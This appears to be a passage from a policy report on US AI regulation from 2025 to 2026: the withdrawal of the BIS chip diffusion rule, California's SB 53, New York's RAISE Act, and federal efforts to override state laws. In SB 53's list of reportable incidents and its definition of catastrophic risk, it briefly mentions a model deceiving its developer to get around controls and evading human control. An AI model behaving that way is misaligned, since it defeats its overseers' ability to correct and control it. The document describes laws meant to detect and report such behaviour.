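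The critics said much less about reporting. In February 2025 Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centres. BIS could therefore have dropped the caps to make the rule more acceptable to at least one of the largest cloud companies, and still collected much of the information the rule would have produced.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented the rule as a way to advance innovation and protect national security. Its defenders also argued that controls on China were useless if Chinese companies could obtain the chips through other countries. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, supported the rule in April 2025 but asked BIS to tighten it by lowering the size limit for small orders exempt from licensing, because smugglers could exploit the exemption.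 It also asked BIS to spend more on enforcement. Nvidia responded by mocking Anthropic's stories of smuggled chips.

Later events partly supported the defenders' main argument. The Trump administration also came to regard the resale and remote use of chips through other countries as serious problems, and in November 2026 it required licences for some of the same places. This supports the case for tracking chips in those countries, but not for capping sales to about 120 countries.

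### The announcement of 13 May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, arguing that it would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Officials promised to formally repeal it through a notice in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, enforcement staff were not to apply the rule in the meantime, including the licensing requirements due to start on 15 May.

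BIS changed course before companies had to comply, so the information duties never began in practice. If it had required compliance in January, it would have had four months of applications and certificates by then. Biden's officials had delayed compliance to help the companies, but the delay also allowed their successors to abandon the rule before it had produced any evidence of its value or cost.

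BIS did not explain why it was giving up the data along with the country caps. It could have announced that it would not enforce the caps but still expected exporters to submit certificates from large buyers. Instead, it published only its guidance on suspicious customers, which created no general duty to report.

### What non-enforcement meant for companies

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out that, despite the announcement, the relevant provisions would remain unchanged until the promised notice appeared.

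Suppose an exporter wanted to send 10,000 A100s to a Malaysian buyer in June 2025. The chips' combined score was almost 50 million, too high for the small-order exception, so the text of the regulation required a licence. The announcement meant that BIS would not punish the exporter for shipping without one. However, the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so officials under the president who takes office in January 2029 could, in theory, still pursue the shipment.

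The exporter would have had a good defence, since BIS had publicly told companies that it would not apply the rule. The practical risk for this kind of sale was therefore small, but a cautious company might still have asked its lawyers for an opinion before promising in a contract to obey all export laws.

A worse problem was that the diffusion rule had rewritten older controls. Before January 2025, exporters had needed licences for particular groups of countries, including those under US arms embargoes. BIS replaced those rules with the worldwide requirement, and its announcement that it would not enforce the diffusion rule did not restore them. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear from May 2025 onwards which parts of the rule remained valid, especially those that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

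That uncertainty may have contributed to a dispute in 2026 over Chinese-owned companies outside China. On 31 May, BIS issued guidance that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to these companies in any country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the requirement back to November 2023, so BIS was presenting it as an existing duty. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month enforcement gap might have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump officials disagreed over whether the gap had existed.

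Companies also wanted to know whether they could still use the parts of the rule that helped them. One exception let exporters supply advanced chips without a licence to private factories and warehouses outside the arms-embargoed countries, provided they kept the six-monthly accounts. A manufacturer that used this exception in 2025 was relying on a rule that BIS had publicly rejected.

### The search for a replacement

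BIS was much slower to replace the rule than to withdraw it. It listed a replacement in the Unified Agenda of September 2025 and sent a draft to the White House for review in early 2026, but withdrew it on 13 March. The draft never became a proposed rule, so it placed no new duties on companies and the public had no formal chance to comment.

BIS meanwhile changed its controls one at a time. In January 2026 it issued a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it would consider applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The chips include Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In return, exporters must certify that there are enough chips for American customers, have the chips tested by a third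 party in the United States, and check who the buyers are and who could use the chips remotely.

This policy loosened limits on sales but added new demands for information. The administration was evidently willing to ask exporters detailed questions when it saw a direct connection to China.

### The repeal of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the repeal notice on 19 November 2026, just over 18 months after promising it. The notice was part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule on chips that Chinese and other restricted companies rent in foreign data centres. BIS wrote in it that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". BIS says the new rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is unusual for an export control that BIS has to administer.

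BIS skipped the usual round of comments before the rule took effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip this step. BIS had created the diffusion rule the same way, so it did not need a slower process to remove it. The long wait was apparently a choice, or a result of disagreement over what should come next.

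According to Gayed, BIS deleted the worldwide licence requirement, the exceptions for allies and small orders, the validated end-user programme for data centres, and the controls on model weights. A future administration would have to write a new rule to bring these duties back, because it can no longer just start enforcing the old text.

BIS kept the exception for factories and warehouses, as Morrison Foerster notes. Unless BIS changed its terms, exporters using that exception must still account for the chips at each site every six months. This may be the only information duty that survives from the diffusion rule, and exporters keep the accounts in their own files.

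### What exporters and data centres still have to report

Under the November rule, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. They do not need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must then report to BIS. Gayed writes that the reports are monthly and that the first cycle began on 1 December 2026.

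American cloud companies have built data centres in several of these countries, so the monthly reports should help BIS track the growth of their clusters there. BIS's 2024 proposal would have required only quarterly reports from AI developers, but it covered training runs and clusters owned by American companies anywhere, whereas the monthly reports cover chip exports to five countries.

Foreign data centres that already rent significant computing power to Chinese and other restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will learn from their applications about commercial relationships that it previously had little right to ask about. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A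 Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that exporters needed a licence to ship to China.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together when it applies the threshold, so a company cannot stay below it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites, as it could have under the 2023 order. But BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops use to suggest products. Data centre operators will have to find out what their Chinese customers are running before they can rely on this exemption, and those customers have an incentive to describe their work as recommendations.

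Several other duties predate the November rule. The advance notices for less restricted chips existed before the diffusion rule, and Gayed does not list them among the deletions, though BIS may have removed the questions about clusters. Exporters selling to China under the January 2026 policy must still supply the certifications it requires. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published a day after the diffusion rule, also requires chip factories to check certain chip designers and report on them. It aims to stop restricted companies from having advanced chips made for them under another name. Trump's officials kept that rule and made it stricter in November 2026.

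The surviving duties mostly concern where hardware goes. An exporter may have to tell BIS who bought a chip and who will use it, but not whether the customer trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Exporters also have a stronger reason to report than AI developers did under the 2023 order, because BIS can block a sale by refusing a licence.

The new controls have already caused disruption. In late November, TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reported that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. A few days later, Malaysia asked the US government which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips. Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia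 asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have been collecting licence applications for large sales to Malaysia since May 2025.

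## 2025: California and New York pass narrower transparency laws

While federal officials were abandoning their AI reporting rules, California and New York each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Neither law sets a safety standard for releasing a model.

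### The report Newsom commissioned

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate the most advanced models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticized SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach but did not endorse any bill.

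Under this approach, the state would let developers choose their own precautions but require them to explain their choices publicly. Outsiders would then check the companies' accounts through independent evaluations, incident reports and whistleblowers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, quotes the report's warning based on the example of tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

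The experts wanted disclosure early because it would produce the evidence that Newsom had found lacking in 2024. They called incident reporting a "critical first step" towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. Some of their own evidence was available only because companies had published it voluntarily. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

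But the experts thought disclosure was not enough, because a developer can disclose only what it knows. They called third-party assessment "essential", arguing that outside testers were more numerous and diverse than a company's own staff and had no commercial ties to it. Commenters on a draft in March had warned that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for their work. Legislators followed the advice on disclosure much more closely than the advice on outside assessment.

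### What SB 53 requires

Senator Wiener's new bill at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it in that form by 37 votes to none in May 2025. He added the disclosure duties in July, three weeks after the report came out.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. BIS's 2024 proposal had left unclear whether they counted.

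Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, counted five such companies when Newsom signed the bill: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

**Safety framework.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law leaves the content of these policies to the developer. For example, a developer must explain how it sets its threshold for help with biological weapons, but it can choose any threshold. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

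**Report at release.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, which most of them already publish with a new model. Developers do not need to report on models that only their own staff use.

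Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are confidential, although Wiener's July version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments themselves.

**Incidents.** A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

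- theft or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incident reports, without naming the companies.

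Under SB 53, companies may black out passages in published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 gives officials no right to see the full version on request, though a court could presumably order a company to produce it in a lawsuit.

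**Penalties.** The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a document or report an incident, makes a misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. The law sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents.

A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. But SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about failure to disclose, because the state can seek a fine for it even if nobody was harmed or in danger.

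### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53. The bill required safety protocols and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers could have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, as long as there was evidence that the theft had increased the risk of critical harm. State officials could read most of the passages that companies redacted.

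Hochul waited six months, then proposed replacing almost all of New York's bill with California's wording. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators negotiated some tougher provisions back in. Hochul objected in her approval memo that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

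OpenAI and Leading the Future had also lobbied her to align the bill with SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Leading the Future is a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, companies that had opposed it or asked for exemptions were promoting it as the model for other states.

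Hochul signed the June text in December because legislators had promised to amend it. They repealed it and replaced it with a new version, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

The new version has California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that most of the changes bring it into line with SB 53. The main differences are these:

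- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The clock starts once they reasonably believe that one has occurred, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, so they cannot wait until they are certain.
- They must describe their safety plans "in detail", as the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* puts it.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will oversee the law and publish an annual report. Fees from the developers will pay for it.
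- The department can write rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that these may include "additional reporting or publication requirements".
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its fee, under the section on *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). It must renew the statement every two years.

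A company that discovers a reportable incident on 1 March has until 16 March to tell California but only until 4 March to tell New York. Companies that operate in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline, so New York's rule may speed up California's reports too.

The filing requirement resembles a registration system, but the penalty for not filing is low. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing, about $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives the maximum penalties for other violations as $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the June bill.

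### The three measures compared

The table measures both laws against SB 1047, using the final version of each.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required, with rules precise enough for outsiders to check | Softened: the company describes its approach | Softened, but with more detail than in California |
| Account of each model's risks | Signed statement to the Attorney General, updated yearly | Softened: public summary at release | Softened, much as in California |
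| Summary of risks from internal use | No separate duty | Added: confidential, normally quarterly | Added: confidential and quarterly |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Softened: 15 days | Kept: 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Reasonable care, and no release of unreasonably risky models | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
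| Compute providers' customer records | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Softened: safety staff only | Left to existing state law |
| New oversight body | Nine-member board | Dropped | Kept in another form: a fee-funded office |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of a model's computing cost, then 30 percent, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

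Legislators dropped every duty that would have restricted how companies build or release models, and kept most of the duties to disclose. The main exception was the audit requirement, which they dropped even though its purpose was to check the disclosures.

### How the audit clause disappeared

SB 53 had no audit requirement until July 2025, when the Assembly committee persuaded Wiener to add one. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it had followed its own safety protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to tell. The Attorney General would have received a summary of the auditor's report.

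The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It chose 2030 in response to the complaint that there were too few auditors, reasoning that a firm date would encourage people to enter the business. It also cited New York, calling audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the RAISE Act and SB 53.

That comparison was out of date because the committee had linked to an earlier draft of New York's bill. The RAISE Act as introduced would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but according to MultiState, an amendment had removed that requirement.

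California's clause had been removed by the time legislators voted in September. The San Francisco Public Press reported that nobody at the Capitol took responsibility for removing it. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the paper asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

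Before the committee added audits, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had written to ask that release reports contain only a high-level summary of a company's tests and of third-party assessments, "if any". The final wording is close to that request, though this does not prove that the Chamber got the audits removed.

Companies may have cared more about the precedent, or about giving an outsider access to their internal records, than about the cost of audits or the shortage of auditors. Cost and the shortage are weak explanations for the deletion, because companies would not have paid for an audit until 2030 and the committee had allowed more than four years for the market to grow.

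### What the companies asked for

The Chamber's letter was the most detailed list of industry demands, and legislators met many of them. They dropped a requirement to describe safety measures "in specific detail", which the Chamber had compared to making a bank publish the location of its security cameras. They excluded harm from information that was already public. They removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

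The Chamber did not get the 60 days it wanted for companies to correct violations before facing a fine. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still listed it as an opponent, along with the trade group TechNet, which had held discussions with Wiener.

It also used Newsom's veto message to argue against the new bill, saying that a law based on company size would miss small but dangerous models. Legislators more or less conceded the point by writing into SB 53 that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that another law might then be necessary.

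Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, criticized SB 53 for relying on a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but that threshold was in SB 1047, not SB 53. The July amendments to SB 53 introduced a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, which legislators later raised to $500 million.

Anthropic was the only large developer to publicly support the bill, and it gave Wiener's office what Mebust called "technical assistance". OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or international standards as complying with state rules, and the final law allows a version of this for incident reports. Google took no public position. Meta started a political fund to oppose AI regulation.

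Some changes made the bill stricter for companies. The July amendments lowered the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. The final law is also tougher than the July version on ordinary paperwork failures. For an accidental failure that endangered nobody, such as a late report, the July version capped the fine at $10,000 and gave the company 30 days to fix the problem first. The Attorney General can now seek up to $1 million, although the amount must reflect the violation's severity. The San Francisco Public Press describes the maximum fine as falling from $10 million to $1 million, but the higher figure applied only to repeated, knowing violations that endangered people.

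The narrower definition of an incident was a more serious loss. The July version of the bill would have required companies to report any theft of a model's weights. An amendment on 5 September required a report only if somebody died or was injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. A report made only after someone is hurt may come too late to help.

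### Whether the whistleblower protection works

Early versions of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members. In the first week of September, legislators limited the new protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, said companies had worried about bad publicity and leaked trade secrets, and that Encode had wanted a balance.

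The Chamber had also asked legislators to protect fewer people, but it had suggested a way to keep covering contractors without calling them employees. The final law is narrower on this point than the Chamber, one of its main opponents, had proposed.

Some early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the change "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger was large enough to qualify. The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 protects most disclosures only after someone has been hurt.

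SB 53 lets a covered employee disclose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk before it causes harm, or any violation of the statute. The four kinds of incident help define which employees are covered, but they do not limit what those employees can report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* stresses the right to report violations. If a company skips a safety test that it promised in its framework, it violates SB 53, and a member of the safety team can report that the same day.

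The critics are right that SB 53 leaves out some workers. An engineer outside the safety team can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 does not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law. It does not protect contractors at all, although they may do some of the testing. Rosenberg's complaint is also partly justified, because few employees could show in advance that a flaw might kill more than 50 people.

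Covered employees do gain some practical help. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with directors quarterly. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law overall but welcomes the internal channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights.

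### Whether the laws only copy what companies already did

Even SB 53's supporters said it required little of the industry. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the July version as writing voluntary commitments into law. The Secure AI Project told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If so, the public may learn little from the law that companies would not have disclosed anyway.

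Supporters replied that the companies' disclosure practices were uneven and not binding. Legislators wrote in SB 53 that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. CSIS reported that most companies received low grades for their voluntary frameworks, which supports this claim. The law is therefore likely to have the largest effect on the companies that had disclosed least.

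The law also makes the commitments in a developer's framework enforceable. Suppose a developer commits to testing every new model for hacking abilities, but skips the tests to release a model ahead of a rival. Before 2026, it mainly risked criticism. Now it risks a fine for breaking its framework, and another if it misleads the public about having done so.

But a company can lower its standards by changing the framework before it releases the model, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is still an improvement on voluntary frameworks, which a company could weaken without explaining why.

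Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may also encourage them to write vague ones. A promise to "conduct appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. The Chamber had argued that developers should not have to keep using a particular safeguard just because they had published it, and the final text requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" each subject. Removing the auditors took away the best protection against vagueness, because they would have had to point out passages too vague to check. New York's requirement for detail may partly make up for this, depending on how strictly the new office interprets "detail".

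Woodside defended the transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators decide what to regulate next. The same reasoning is in the California report, and it is the best argument for a modest law. The argument holds only if companies disclose enough for legislators to learn something new.

The laws will also have less effect if officials cannot enforce them. A contributor to the California report told CalMatters (2025) that SB 53's effect would depend heavily on the resources of the agencies responsible. California's Department of Justice had estimated it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra money. That estimate predates the decision to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. New York avoided part of this problem by charging developers fees.

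## 2025 to 2026: federal attempts to override the state laws

In May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that ban, but the White House and members of Congress have since tried several other ways to override state law. By early December 2026, none had overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, but Colorado had repealed its own broader AI law before it took effect.

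### The ten-year moratorium

The House put the ban in Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which it passed by 215 votes to 214. The ban would have stopped states and cities, with some exceptions, from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. The bill set no federal requirements to replace the state laws. Under the ban, California could still have passed SB 53 but could not have fined anyone under it until 2035.

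Senate Republicans were passing the package under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no budgetary purpose. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on new federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the package.

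The margin overstates the opposition, because the moratorium was certain to fail by then and even Cruz voted to remove it. But its opponents did include 40 attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium, though the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it.

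Republican leaders in the House tried again that November through the annual defence bill, which Congress can hardly avoid passing. Trump publicly demanded a single federal standard. Weaver and Cease record in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* that a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a federal ban. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Negotiators left the measure out of the bill.

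### The executive order of December 2025

Having failed twice in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" and gives federal officials these instructions:

| Who | What they had to do | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
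| Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; still unpublished in late April |
| Commerce | Bar states with listed laws from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Missed; no notice by late September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models change "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Missed; no statement by late April |
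| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Depends on the list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a law to Congress | None | Four pages in March 2026 |

The order names only Colorado's law. But Commerce's list had to include laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, so the administration clearly had transparency laws in mind too.

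By contrast, Trump instructed the FCC to consider a new federal reporting duty less than a year after he cancelled the previous one, on condition that the new duty preempted conflicting state laws. He was apparently willing to accept mandatory disclosure if the federal government controlled it. But the FCC would have trouble justifying such a rule. Congress gave it power over telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, and a court would probably want clearer authority before letting it regulate AI developers and override state statutes.

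Axios reported in April 2026 (*Trump's missed AI deadlines*) that officials had not delivered the three measures due on 11 March. An FTC spokesman said the agency's statement would come "very soon". Axios called the assignments tough because the agencies had little time to write novel policies that could survive in court.

### What an executive order can do to a state statute

A president can give orders to federal agencies but not to state legislatures, governors or attorneys general. State AI laws therefore remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened, according to *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen's advice to clients. California could still have fined a company that stopped publishing its safety framework because of the order.

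The order could still put pressure on states. The Justice Department can sue, but it has to persuade a judge that a state's law is unlawful. Agencies can write rules that preempt state law. They can also withhold grants, but generally only on conditions that Congress has authorised, and the order itself limits the broadband penalty to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

That penalty could be large. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) puts the federal broadband programme at $42 billion. Up to $21 billion of that is for purposes other than building networks, and states with listed AI laws would lose this money. The statute lets the agency that runs the programme approve any use it considers necessary for the programme's goals, but it is a stretch to read this discretion over spending as a power to judge a state's AI laws.

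By late September 2026, Commerce had published neither the notice about AI laws nor its general guidance on the leftover money. The delay held up funds for every state, including those with no AI laws, and senators from both parties complained. California and Illinois were still waiting for their main broadband agreements to be completed, but Roll Call does not link this to their AI laws.

Trump also told agencies to look for other grants that they could make conditional. A state that already had a conflicting AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

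According to Axios, White House officials have also directly lobbied legislators in Republican-led states to change AI bills the officials disliked. This lobbying may limit new laws more than the formal parts of the order do, because a court has nothing to review when a legislator drops a bill in response.

### What the litigation task force has done

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force one day before the deadline. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. Its members come from the department's Civil Division and senior offices, including the Solicitor General's. As in the order, the legal grounds for a challenge are that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations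 or is "otherwise unlawful". The memo does not name any law to be challenged.

The department's first case was against Colorado, where on 24 April 2026 it moved to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed two weeks earlier. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) says this was the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law. In August the department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI in a suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" (turning ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes), according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a filing lets the government give its view without becoming a party.

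As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. In both known cases, it backed a company that had already sued, and no large developer seems to have challenged the frontier laws in court. Several of those developers had asked for laws like SB 53, or had at least preferred them to the alternatives, so suing would have been awkward for them.

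In November, the department went on to create a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### Why Colorado's law fell

Unlike the frontier laws, Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. It applied to the businesses using these systems as well as to their developers, and required both to assess risks, notify the state attorney general of certain problems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

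The end came quickly:

- **9 April 2026:** xAI sued.
- **24 April:** the Justice Department moved to join the case.
- **27 April:** a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law for the time being.
- **1 May:** legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189.
- **14 May:** Polis signed it.

The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase "diversity". That argument would not work against SB 53, which sets no rules for how developers' models treat people.

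Colorado's attorney general and xAI jointly asked for the court order that blocked enforcement of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI had not yet made. No judge had decided that the law was unconstitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* correctly describes the order as blocking enforcement, but this could suggest that xAI had won its case.

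Federal pressure probably sped up the repeal more than it caused it. When Polis signed the 2024 law, he complained that it created a "complex compliance regime". Businesses had lobbied against it for two years, and a working group he convened in autumn 2025 had drafted the recommendations behind the new bill. The final votes were 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). These margins suggest the 2024 law had few defenders left, even in a legislature controlled by Democrats.

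The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI obtains an injunction. It still requires much disclosure, but almost all of it to customers. Developers must give the businesses that use their systems technical documentation, and those businesses must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. Someone refused a loan, for example, must get an explanation within 30 days. Legislators removed the duty of care, the risk assessments and the notices to the attorney general. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the state can act.

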